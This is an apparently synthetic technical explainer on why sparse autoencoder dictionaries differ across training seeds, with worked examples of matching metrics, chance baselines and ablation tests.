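# Non-uniqueness of Sparse Dictionaries Across Seeds and Training Runs

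## Sparse dictionaries and what counts as a separate training run

A sparse dictionary is a list of directions, often many thousands, learned from a neural network's internal activity. A weighted sum of just a few of them approximates any one snapshot of that activity. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain a network's behavior from its internal computation, try to describe what each direction represents. They usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on recordings of the larger network's activity.

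Training the same SAE twice produces two different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the random numbers at the start of training. For Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tried, only 30% of the entries appeared in both dictionaries. To interpret that percentage, we need to know what an entry is and which differences between dictionaries are superficial.

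### Activations and neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. In GPT-2 small, an older open model used in many of these experiments, the vector has 768 entries. Researchers often record it from the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a shared communication channel. Each component of the network takes the stream's running total as input and adds its own output to it.

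A neuron is a single unit whose output is one number. Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts with no visible connection, and the field calls them polysemantic. Some come close to the more convenient case, in which a neuron has one meaning. Barez and colleagues illustrate this case with a neuron that outputs a large value whenever the token is "blue" and stays near zero otherwise. When a researcher changes its value by hand, the model's output shifts towards or away from blue things.

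Geometry alone can produce polysemantic neurons. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) draw a layer with two neurons and two features, where a feature is a property of the input such as "mentions a dog". If French text moves the activations along the first neuron's axis and dogs move them along the second's, each neuron has one meaning. If both directions rotate by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both properties. The directions are still perpendicular and each still represents one property, so no information is lost.

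A layer may also hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Shi and colleagues work through an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength *t*, measuring the activation vector along the three directions gives *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. Setting the negative values to zero gives the exact strengths of all three features. But if all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as when none is active. Packing features this tightly works only while few are active at once, so methods for recovering them are designed to represent each activation vector using few features.

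All of this assumes that a feature is a direction, and an SAE's dictionary contains only directions. Barez and colleagues allow for features that are curved surfaces in activation space. There is evidence that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, though Shi and colleagues treat that evidence as contested.

### How an SAE encodes and reconstructs

Write *h* for an activation vector with *d* entries and *F* for the width of the dictionary, the number of latents in it. A latent is one entry of the dictionary, and researchers keep the word apart from "feature", the concept they take a latent to stand for. The SAE computes

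$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, turns *h* into a vector *z* of *F* numbers, one per latent, nearly all of them zero. The decoder, on the right, uses *z* to build an approximation $\hat{h}$ of *h*. Each latent *i* has an encoder vector $e_i$, which is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The encoder vector determines when and how strongly the latent fires, and the decoder vector is what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The *b* terms are constant offsets, and σ sets most values to zero and lets no negative ones through.

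For example, suppose a dictionary has two latents in two dimensions, with decoder vectors $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, encoder vectors $e_1 = (1, -0.75)$ and $e_2 = (0, 1.25)$, and zero offsets. For the activation vector $h = (5, 4)$, the first latent takes the value 5 − 3 = 2 and the second takes 1.25 × 4 = 5. The decoder adds 2 × (1, 0) to 5 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (5, 4) back. The vectors $e_1$ and $d_1$ differ because the two decoder vectors are not orthogonal, so $e_1$ has to subtract the part of $h$ that belongs to the second latent.

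Real dictionaries are much wider than the space they describe. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, mostly train 16,384 latents on GPT-2 activations, more than twenty per dimension, and allow 64 of them to be active on any one token. With so many latents, countless different choices of *z* would give the same $\hat{h}$, and the demand for sparsity has to pick among them. The training loss therefore has two parts:

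$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. *S* penalises values of *z* that are not sparse, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers often judge a finished dictionary by its explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

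SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The L1 SAE sets negative values to zero (ReLU) and penalizes the sum of the activations in *z*. That penalty also pulls every active value towards zero, and finding the λ that gives a desired number of active latents takes trial and error.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues brought the TopK SAE to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). This SAE keeps the *k* largest latent values on each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty and the researcher chooses *k* directly.

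*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes an SAE that keeps the *n* × *k* largest activations across a batch of *n* inputs. In the paper's tests, some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide selection.

The JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. It leaves a latent's value unchanged if it is above the threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training penalizes the number of active latents rather than the size of their values.

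Gated and Matryoshka SAEs also recur in the literature. A Gated SAE computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested portions of its dictionary, each of which must reconstruct the activations without the latents that come after it.

### Changes that leave the function alone

If the two latents in the dictionary above swap places, both weight matrices change, and *z* for the same input becomes (5, 2) instead of (2, 5). The reconstruction of this input is still (5, 4), and the reconstructions of all other inputs are unchanged too. Comparing the old and new dictionaries position by position gives a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of 0.6 between decoder vectors. Someone might conclude from this that two runs had learned different things, even though the latents are identical. A dictionary of width *F* has *F*!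 such orderings. An ordinary SAE does not favor any of them, so Paulo and Belrose expect different orders even from two runs that learn exactly the same latents. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) remove this freedom by building an SAE whose latents have a strict order.

Scale is also partly arbitrary. If we multiply $e_1$ by ten and divide $d_1$ by ten, the first latent fires at 20 instead of 2 but still contributes 20 × (0.1, 0) = (2, 0). If the latent has a non-zero encoder offset, that must also be multiplied by ten, as must the threshold in a JumpReLU SAE.

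This freedom is a problem in an L1 SAE because training can use it to lower the L1 penalty without changing the output. In the example, dividing both encoder vectors by ten and multiplying both decoder vectors by ten cuts the penalty from 7 to 0.7. Bussmann and colleagues explain that the standard remedy is to hold every decoder vector at length one. Gerasimov and colleagues also normalise the decoder after training and scale the encoder inversely to preserve the output.

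In a TopK SAE, rescaling one latent can change the reconstruction, because only the *k* largest activations are kept. With *k* = 1, the example keeps the second latent, whose activation is 5, over the first, whose activation is 2. If the first latent's encoder vector is scaled up tenfold and its decoder vector scaled down to match, its activation becomes 20, so the SAE keeps it instead, and the reconstruction changes from (3, 4) to (2, 0). Only scaling all latents by the same factor leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and requiring decoder vectors of length one rules that out too.

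Flipping a latent's sign is not a symmetry of these models, because a reversed decoder vector would need a negative activation to compensate, and the outputs of σ are never negative.

So two dictionaries count as the same if some reordering and rescaling turns one into the other. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write this as a condition on the decoder vectors: for every $d_i$ in one dictionary there is a partner in the other with

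$$d_i = \lambda_i\, d'_{\pi(i)}, \qquad \lambda_i \neq 0,$$

where π is a reordering that uses each latent once. (They permit a negative λ, a little more generous than the SAE itself.) If the data fix a dictionary up to these changes, the dictionary is identifiable. No two real runs satisfy the equation to the last decimal, so in practice researchers ask how near to parallel the partners are.

### What can differ between two runs

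A run is one complete training of a dictionary. The language model stays frozen, and only the SAE starts from scratch. Papers usually label runs by their seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. The same seed reproduces the same sequence of random numbers, but papers differ in what those numbers control, and the difference is important.

Seeds nearly always control the initial weights. Each latent starts out pointing in a random direction, often with its encoder vector a copy of its decoder vector, which Gao and colleagues found helps keep latents from becoming permanently inactive. Training then moves the latents from these starting points. The loss has many local optima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to this.

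The order of the data is a separate source of randomness. An SAE trains on batches of activations, usually in shuffled order. Gerasimov and colleagues, for instance, keep a store of about 262,000 token activations and draw 8,192 at random for each training step. They fix the seed for this draw across all runs, so every SAE trains on the same batches in the same order.

Two runs might also train on different text, either different samples from one corpus or different corpora. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), the seed sets both the initial weights and the samples used for training and evaluation. Two seeds in that paper therefore differ in more ways than two seeds in Paulo and Belrose's, where the SAEs get the same data in the same order.

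Finally, a researcher can change the settings: the width, *k* or λ, the length of training, or the type of SAE. Some disagreement is then unavoidable. For example, a one-to-one pairing between dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents leaves half of the larger one unmatched. Paulo and Belrose varied width, *k* and training length one at a time, and compared SAEs with the same settings but different initial weights. This shows how a setting affects agreement between seeds. Comparing a narrow dictionary with a wide one instead tests whether the latents depend on the setting.

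Most studies of seed dependence, including those by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues, vary only the initial weights. Song and colleagues likewise train with five seeds on identical synthetic data. Differences between the dictionaries then can't come from the data or the settings. But these experiments leave out some of what changes when a second laboratory repeats an analysis from scratch, with its own sample of text and probably its own *k*.

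### A complete list of features

Much of the interest in SAEs came from the hope of a method that could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and of using the resulting list to check that "a model will never lie". Paulo and Belrose trace each part of this hope to an earlier text. Song and colleagues describe the same goal as finding a canonical set of features, meaning units that are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller ones).

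A full inventory of what a model represents appeals to safety researchers because behavioural testing is limited. Tests can show that a model has a capability but, as Barez and colleagues point out, they cannot verify that a capability is absent. They also cannot reliably expose an intention that the model keeps out of its outputs, or guarantee anything about inputs unlike the ones tested. With a full inventory, an auditor could look for deception, for example, and treat its absence from the inventory as evidence, but any gap in the inventory would undermine that inference.

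Making an SAE larger does not by itself make its dictionary complete. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Anthropic's researchers trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, but only about 12 million of those latents fired in a long stretch of text. The researchers chose both sizes, and Shi and colleagues warn against reading them as counts of features. They cite the release notes of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs, which say that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

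Retraining is an easy way to test whether SAEs find a model's true features, because it doesn't require knowing what those features are. If a model has one correct list of features and SAEs find it, two runs on the same activations should return the same latents, apart from order and scale. If they don't, at least one of the two lists is missing something or has divided the activations differently. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since a shared training objective could lead every run to the same wrong list.

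## Matching latents across runs by direction

To say how far two runs agree, researchers need a rule for which latents correspond and how close a pair must be. Most compare decoder vectors. They scale every decoder vector in both dictionaries to length one and compute the cosine similarity between each latent in the first dictionary and each latent in the second:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert d'_j \rVert}.$$

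The cosine similarities fill an *F* × *F* matrix, which has about 268 million entries for two dictionaries of 16,384 latents. A measure then pairs rows with columns by some rule and summarizes the cosines of the pairs. Published measures mostly build the matrix the same way and differ in the pairing rule and the summary.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

The cheapest rule pairs each latent with whichever latent in the other dictionary has the highest cosine with it, which is the largest entry in its row. The average of these row maxima is the mean maximum cosine similarity, or MMCS:

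$$\text{MMCS}(D, D') = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \max_j\, C_{ij}.$$

The measure goes back to Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, published in December 2022. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, built artificial activations out of chosen directions, trained an L1 SAE on them, and found the learned direction closest to each true one. They then wanted to judge dictionaries trained on a real language model, where nobody knows the true directions. They reasoned that there are many wrong dictionaries but only one right one, so two dictionaries of the right width should agree with each other more than wrong ones do. On the artificial data, agreement did peak at the right width. On a small six-layer transformer, the pattern was too faint to show which width was right. The researchers were using MMCS between two learned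 dictionaries to choose settings, and it only later became a test of whether SAEs find the same latents twice.

Every latent has a nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if the two are dissimilar. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents. One latent in the wider dictionary fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the narrower one is a latent for "suggest", "note" and "report", with a cosine similarity of only 0.35. The same post notes that the measure is not symmetric, since starting from the narrow dictionary gives 768 maxima and starting from the wide one gives 1,536. Several latents can also share a nearest neighbour, and Conjecture's researchers acknowledged that MMCS does not account for redundant copies.

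One-to-one matching rules out sharing. Each latent in either dictionary gets exactly one partner, and of all *F*! possible pairings the rule picks the one with the highest total cosine. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds that pairing without trying them all. Song and colleagues average over it to get the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC:

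$$\text{PW-MCC}(D, D') = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \bigl|C_{i\,\pi(i)}\bigr|,$$

where π runs over all reorderings. They took the measure from independent component analysis, an older technique for separating mixed signals. A value of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical up to order and scale (and sign, because of the absolute value). Some researchers report a distance instead. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, use one minus the mean matched cosine, so a lower number means closer agreement.

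A case small enough to do by hand shows how far the two rules can diverge. Suppose runs A and B each learn three latents, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Under nearest-neighbour matching, A1 and A2 both match B1, at 0.95 and 0.80, and A3 matches B3 at 0.30. The mean is 0.683, and two of the three latents have a match above 0.7. Under one-to-one matching, only one of A1 and A2 can match B1. The total is 1.75 if A1 takes B1 and A2 takes B2, and 1.30 if they are swapped, so A2 is matched to B2 at 0.50. The mean falls to 0.583, and only one latent has a match above 0.7.

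Nearest-neighbour matching from B's side gives a different result again. The column maxima are 0.95, 0.50 and 0.30, so their mean is 0.583 and there is one match. The measured fraction of shared latents is therefore two thirds when matching from A's side and one third when matching from B's.

Both answers are valid. Run A may have split into two latents something that run B covers with one. The value of 0.80 is a fair measure of how close run B came to A2's direction, but A2 has no counterpart if the question is whether the runs produced the same list of units.

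One-to-one matching maximises the total cosine similarity, which can leave fewer good pairs than another matching would. For example, if each run has two latents, the cosines between the first run's latents and the second's might be (0.75, 0.60) and (0.60, 0.40). The algorithm chooses the two 0.60 pairs, which total 1.20, over the 0.75 and 0.40 pairs, which total 1.15. No matched pair then has a cosine above 0.7, although the other matching included one at 0.75.

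In real dictionaries such collisions seem to be rare. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced their nearest-neighbour rule with one-to-one matching and compared the sets of latents that each rule matched. The number of latents in both sets, divided by the number in either, was 0.978. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the Hungarian algorithm pairs the vast majority of latents with their nearest neighbour. The exceptions are latents whose nearest neighbour already has a partner. They still prefer the one-to-one rule on principle. The advantage of nearest-neighbour matching is speed. Finding row maxima takes a number of steps proportional to *F*², while standard versions of the Hungarian algorithm need something like *F*³, which is over four trillion for 16,384 latents. The difference is considerable for Gerasimov and colleagues, who compare each reference run with 95 others.

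### Requiring the encoder to agree

Everything so far uses only decoder vectors. Paulo and Belrose also match encoder vectors, and they run the Hungarian algorithm once on each. Call the two pairings π_dec and π_enc. They count latent *i* as shared only if

$$\pi_{\text{dec}}(i) = \pi_{\text{enc}}(i) = j, \qquad \cos(d_i, d'_j) \ge 0.7, \qquad \cos(e_i, e'_j) \ge 0.7.$$

They chose the double condition to be cautious. A latent's encoder vector depends on the rest of the dictionary, so it can change between runs even when the decoder vector stays the same. In the two-latent example from the previous section, the first latent had decoder vector (1, 0) and encoder vector (1, −0.75). Suppose a second run learns the same (1, 0) but with an orthogonal neighbour, (0, 1). The first latent no longer has to subtract its neighbour's part, so its encoder vector becomes (1, 0). Between the two runs, the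 decoder cosine is 1 and the encoder cosine is 0.8, only because the neighbour changed.

In two dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160m (a small open language model), latents whose encoder and decoder pairings agreed had an average cosine of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for those whose pairings disagreed. So the encoder condition mostly removes latents that the 0.7 cut-off would have rejected anyway. Any latent that passes Paulo and Belrose's rule also has a decoder match of at least 0.7 under the nearest-neighbour rule, but not every latent with such a match passes their rule. For a given pair of dictionaries, their percentage can therefore never exceed a decoder-only percentage, and the two are not directly comparable.

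### Where the cut-off sits

Both groups use a cosine cut-off of 0.7, which is a loose standard for "the same direction". Two unit vectors with that cosine are about 46 degrees apart, and each accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length. Two perpendicular latents in run A can both have a cosine of 0.707 with a latent in run B that points halfway between them, so the nearest-neighbour rule would count both as recovered in run B.

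Song and colleagues tested how the cosine between matched latents relates to their similarity in meaning. They matched latents from two TopK runs on Pythia-160m, had a language model explain each latent, and had a language model rate the similarity of the paired explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.28, pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.12, and the pairs with the lowest cosines, below about 0.11, averaged 1.71. Each average is based on 20 pairs, and the top group spans cosines from 0.58 to 1, so the result supports a cut-off somewhere in the upper range but not 0.7 in particular.

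When Gerasimov and colleagues gradually raised the cut-off for several types of SAE, the share of latents that recur in nearly every run fell for all of them, as it must, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. A comparison between types at one fixed cut-off is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

### Dead latents, ignored signs and activations with a large mean

A dead latent no longer fires on any input. In a plain L1 SAE it receives no gradient, so its decoder vector stays where it was when the latent died. There is no reason to expect that direction to resemble any in another run, so each dead latent lowers the average similarity. If 90% of latents match at 0.80 and the other 10% are dead and match at 0.16, the mean is 0.736. When two runs start from the same weights, dead latents can instead raise the average, since vectors that never move will match perfectly.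 Under MMCS, dead latents count in full in the dictionary being averaged over, but hardly matter in the other one because the maximum usually comes from a live latent.

This may help explain why Paulo and Belrose find that L1 SAEs agree across seeds better than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues find the reverse. Song and colleagues' L1 SAE had a larger group of very rarely active latents, which added almost nothing to its PW-MCC. According to Brzozowski and Chung, participants in the public discussion of Paulo and Belrose's paper suggested different rates of dead latents as a partial explanation. The disagreement is unresolved, but papers should clearly report whether the score counts dead latents.

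The sign of the cosine is a smaller problem. PW-MCC takes the absolute value of each cosine, which makes sense in independent component analysis, where the sign of a recovered signal is arbitrary. In an SAE, though, a latent that adds **d** is not interchangeable with one that adds −**d**. If A3's cosine with B3 in the example above were −0.80 instead of 0.30, the one-to-one mean would rise to 0.75 with absolute values but drop to 0.383 with signs kept, because the best pairing would then avoid that entry.

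Activations with a large average vector cause a subtler error. In many models the cloud of activations sits well away from the origin. Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so any two points in such a cloud look alike, much as all the stars in a distant galaxy lie in nearly the same direction from Earth. Write two vectors as μ + *u* and μ + *u*′, where μ is the average and the deviations *u* and *u*′ are equally long and perpendicular to μ and to each other. Their cosine is

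$$\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2},$$

although the deviations have nothing in common. An average three quarters as long as the deviations is enough to give 0.36.

Brzozowski and Chung measured the effect on k-means centroids, the centres of clusters of activation vectors. For layer 6 of Pythia-160m, the mean cosine between pairs of centroids was 0.362 before they subtracted the average activation and 0.002 after. For the image model DINOv2, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001. They conclude that any method whose dictionary vectors stay close to the average activation will look reproducible on uncentred data, whatever it has learned, and they recommend subtracting the average before clustering and training.

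Their figures are for centroids, not the latents of a finished SAE, so they show how big the error could be for dictionaries that start from centroids or stay tied to them. The disputed case is archetypal dictionaries, which build their vectors out of centroids. An ordinary SAE has a decoder offset that can absorb the average activation, and its latents usually start in random directions, so it is less likely to include the average in every latent.

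### How much agreement chance produces

Even two unrelated dictionaries score above zero, because each latent gets the best of *F* candidates. The cosine between two independent random directions in *d* dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, or 0.036 when *d* = 768. The probability that one such cosine exceeds *x* falls off roughly as exp(−*dx*²/2). With *F* candidates, the largest cosine sits near the value that about one of them should exceed:

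$$F\,e^{-d x^2/2} \approx 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}.$$

For *F* = 16,384 and *d* = 768, ln *F* is 9.70 and the chance level is about 0.16. The formula slightly overestimates this level, and a more careful calculation gives about 0.14. Width has little effect because it enters through a logarithm, but the activation dimension has a large effect. With 128-dimensional activations, 8,192 latents give an estimate of 0.375.

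*[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* (2023) tested the idea on a tiny transformer with activations of that size. The post compared 1,024 latents with a separately trained dictionary of 8,192, and the maximum cosines clustered near 0.3 and near 1. It then repeated the comparison with pairs of dictionaries drawn from a normal distribution. Below a cosine of 0.5, the learned and random histograms were almost the same. By this measure, the poorly matched latents were about as similar to the other dictionary as random vectors would be.

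A cosine of 0.3 is the chance level in 128 dimensions and about twice the chance level in 768. For this reason, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu) reports scores as multiples of the chance level. In a small transformer with 128 dimensions that does arithmetic modulo 113, the MMCS between TopK runs levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. A drawback of this measure is that the maximum multiple depends on the chance level. A perfect score is 3.3 times chance when chance is 0.30, and more than 6 times chance when chance is 0.16.

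*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting every stability score with a random baseline computed for the same measure. When computing time was limited, its SAEs had apparently finished learning to reconstruct while their decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the baseline. The paper also treats scores for pairs of runs as dependent. Nine runs give 36 pairs, but each run appears in eight of them, so error bars that assume 36 independent measurements are too narrow.

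A baseline of vectors drawn from a normal distribution ignores the structure of real dictionaries, which contain clusters and near-duplicates. A better control applies the same random rotation to every decoder vector in one of the two trained dictionaries. The rotation preserves the angles between vectors in that dictionary, and therefore its clusters, but removes any correspondence with the other dictionary. The matching score after rotation is the score expected by chance for dictionaries with this structure.

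Similarity above this control can also arise without shared latents. If all the decoder vectors in both runs lie in the same 100 of the 768 dimensions, but the runs are otherwise unrelated, the formula with *d* = 100 gives a typical best cosine of 0.44. The rotated control stays near 0.16 because the rotation also moves the 100-dimensional region. A common mean direction would have a similar effect. Shared structure like this may explain the 0.33 that Paulo and Belrose found where their two pairings disagreed, which is twice the chance level for that model and width.

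Chance matches affect the count of latents matched above 0.7 cosine similarity much less than they affect the mean similarity. In 768 dimensions, the probability that any of tens of thousands of random directions reaches 0.7 is negligible. Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs trained on the same text would match regardless of what the language model had learned. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that recurred in nearly every run fell sharply across a wide range of cut-offs.

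### What a mean hides

Suppose the latents of one pair of dictionaries all match at a cosine similarity of 0.75, while in another pair 70% match at 0.97 and the rest at 0.24. Both means are 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.7, the first pair shares all its latents and the second shares 70%. With a cut-off of 0.8, the first pair shares none and the second still shares 70%.

Real dictionaries look more like the second pair. Paulo and Belrose also found two humps in their matched cosines, one of close matches and one of poor ones. A PW-MCC of 0.8 is therefore best read as an average over latents that recurred almost unchanged and latents that didn't recur, in unknown proportions. Chance similarity also raises the average. If half the latents match perfectly and the other half only at the chance level of 0.16, the mean is 0.58.

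A histogram of the matched cosines solves that problem for only one pair of runs, and a latent without a match in run B might have one in runs C, D and E. The 2023 post on bimodal features compared the latents of one small dictionary with those of two larger ones. Latents with a cosine near 1 to the first larger dictionary tended to have a cosine near 1 to the second, and the same held for cosines near 0.3, so whether a latent has a match depends largely on the latent itself.

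Gerasimov and colleagues turn this into a number for each latent. They train *N* + 1 SAEs that differ only in their initial weights, choose one as the reference, and count in how many of the other *N* a given latent has a match. With $d_i^{(0)}$ for latent *i* of the reference run and $d_j^{(k)}$ for latent *j* of run *k*, the estimated reappearance probability is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Bigl\{\max_j \cos\bigl(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\bigr) \ge \theta\Bigr\}, \qquad \theta = 0.7.$$

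The term in the sum is 1 if run *k* contains a match and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $\hat{p}_i$ over all latents is the average share of the reference dictionary that has a match in another run, about 0.75 in their main GPT-2 setting. An average of 0.75 could mean that three quarters of the latents always recur and the rest never do, or that every latent recurs three times out of four. In GPT-2 the individual values lie mostly near 1, with a smaller cluster near 0, which is much closer to the first case.

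With only two runs, $\hat{p}_i$ can only be 0 or 1. Gerasimov and colleagues use 96 runs, so *N* = 95. They call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 other runs) and unstable, or run-specific, if it is at most 0.05 (a match in at most four). If a latent's true probability is 0.95, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.02, so its label depends partly on chance. With the main settings, 52% of latents are stable and 10% are run-specific, so comparisons of the two groups leave out more than a third of latents.

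## Matching latents by when they fire and what they do

Decoder cosines, and the reappearance probabilities built on them, compare what two latents add when they fire. They do not measure when the latents fire or how later layers use what they add. Researchers who label a latent from the texts that activate it rely on when it fires, and those who delete a latent to see how the output changes rely on both.

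### How direction and behavior come apart

The previous section compared two runs that both learn the decoder vector (1, 0) but pair it with different encoder vectors, (1, −0.75) in one (call it run A) and (1, 0) in the other (run B). Both dictionaries reconstruct the following three activation vectors perfectly:

| Activation vector | First latent's value in run A | First latent's value in run B |
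|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 2 | 5 |
| (3, 4) | 0 | 3 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |

The latent's decoder directions in runs A and B have cosine similarity 1, but on the input (3, 4) the latent is inactive in run A and has activation 3 in run B. Setting it to zero on this input changes nothing in run A and removes (3, 0) from the reconstruction in run B.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that similarity in firing patterns and similarity in decoder directions don't constrain each other, even when both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. If two properties always occur together at equal strength, a latent for one and a latent for the other fire identically, though their decoder vectors may be perpendicular. If one latent fires on the weak occurrences of a property and another on the strong ones, their decoder vectors are the same but they never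 fire together.

Latents with similar decoder vectors can still affect the output differently, because the later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. Suppose the output depends only on the second coordinate. Decoder vectors along (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but removing one shifts the output in the opposite direction to removing the other. If the later layers are linear, the similarity of the two effects is the similarity of the firing patterns times the cosine between the decoder vectors after those layers transform them. Latents that rarely fire together therefore can't have similar effects, however well their directions match.

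### Correlating activations

To compare firing patterns, a researcher passes the same tokens through both SAEs and records each latent's value on every token. This gives one long list of numbers per latent, nearly all of them zero. The similarity of latent *i* in one run and latent *j* in the other is then

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z'_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_j'^2]}},$$

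where the averages run over tokens. For the two columns in the table above, ρ is 26/√(20 × 50), or 0.82. An ordinary correlation subtracts each list's mean first and gives 0.5 here. On real text the two versions nearly coincide, because a latent that is zero on more than 99% of tokens has a mean close to zero compared with its spread. Nearest-neighbor or one-to-one matching then works on these similarities as it does on cosines.

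The method never compares vectors, so the two dictionaries don't have to describe the same space. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used it in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* to match latents between different language models, whose decoder vectors have no common coordinates.

Matching latents by their activations gives results that depend on the text used. A latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens has only about 100 nonzero activations in a million tokens, and a latent for Python code looks dead on a collection of novels. Activation similarity also needs a chance baseline, as decoder similarity does. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* checks decoder similarity against activation-level and firing-overlap controls.

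### Removing each latent and comparing the outputs

Firing together in the same direction still doesn't guarantee the same effect on the output, and the direct way to find out is to remove each latent and look. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this for two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP (trained on paired images and text). The models cut each image into patches and compute an activation vector for each patch at each of twelve layers. For a latent in one SAE and its match in another, the test goes as follows:

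1. Subtract the first latent's contribution (its value times its decoder vector) from every activation vector at the layer, run the later layers, and record how the final output changes. Call this change δ.
2. Go back to the unedited activations, subtract the matched latent's contribution instead, and record that change, δ′.
3. Compute the output error over a set of images:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}.$$

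A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two changes can be at most half as large as the first change. For example, a match with the right effect at half the strength just passes.

Li trained five L1 SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings: DINOv2 layer 6, SigLIP layer 11, and DINOv2 layer 11 with half as many latents (3,072 instead of 6,144). He sampled 128 latents from each SAE and used the Hungarian algorithm on decoder cosines to find their partners in the other four, which gives 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per setting. He called a match strong if its decoder and encoder cosines both exceeded 0.7, a rule similar to Paulo and Belrose's.

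| | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Main test, 2,560 matched pairs* | | | |
| Pairs that pass | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Strong matches | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Strong matches that fail | 208 | 281 | 226 |
| *Shuffling control, on new images* | | | |
| Matched pairs that pass, of 512 | 54 | 230 | 356 |
| Shuffled pairs that pass, of 1,536 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

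The pass rate in the main test ranges from 12% to 70% across settings. In these settings, every pair that passes is a strong match in direction, but not every strong match passes. At DINOv2 layer 6, 208 of the 512 strong matches (41%) fail. Tightening the tolerance to 0.1 lowers the layer 6 pass rate to 7.5%, and loosening it to 0.5 raises the rate to 16.3%. Neither change affects how the settings rank by pass rate.

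For the shuffling control, Li took 128 latents per setting and paired each with another latent's partner, in three different shuffles. These latents have 128 × 4 = 512 correct pairs per setting, a fifth of the main sample (the 512 strong matches in layer 6 are unrelated). None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs across the three settings passed. The test is therefore not so lenient that any two trained latents pass, but this control is easy to beat because two random latents mostly fire on different patches. Pairing each latent with its second-nearest neighbor would be a harder control.

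Li also isolated the role of firing by copying each SAE, keeping all its decoder vectors and moving the encoder vectors to different latents. Every latent then had a partner with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

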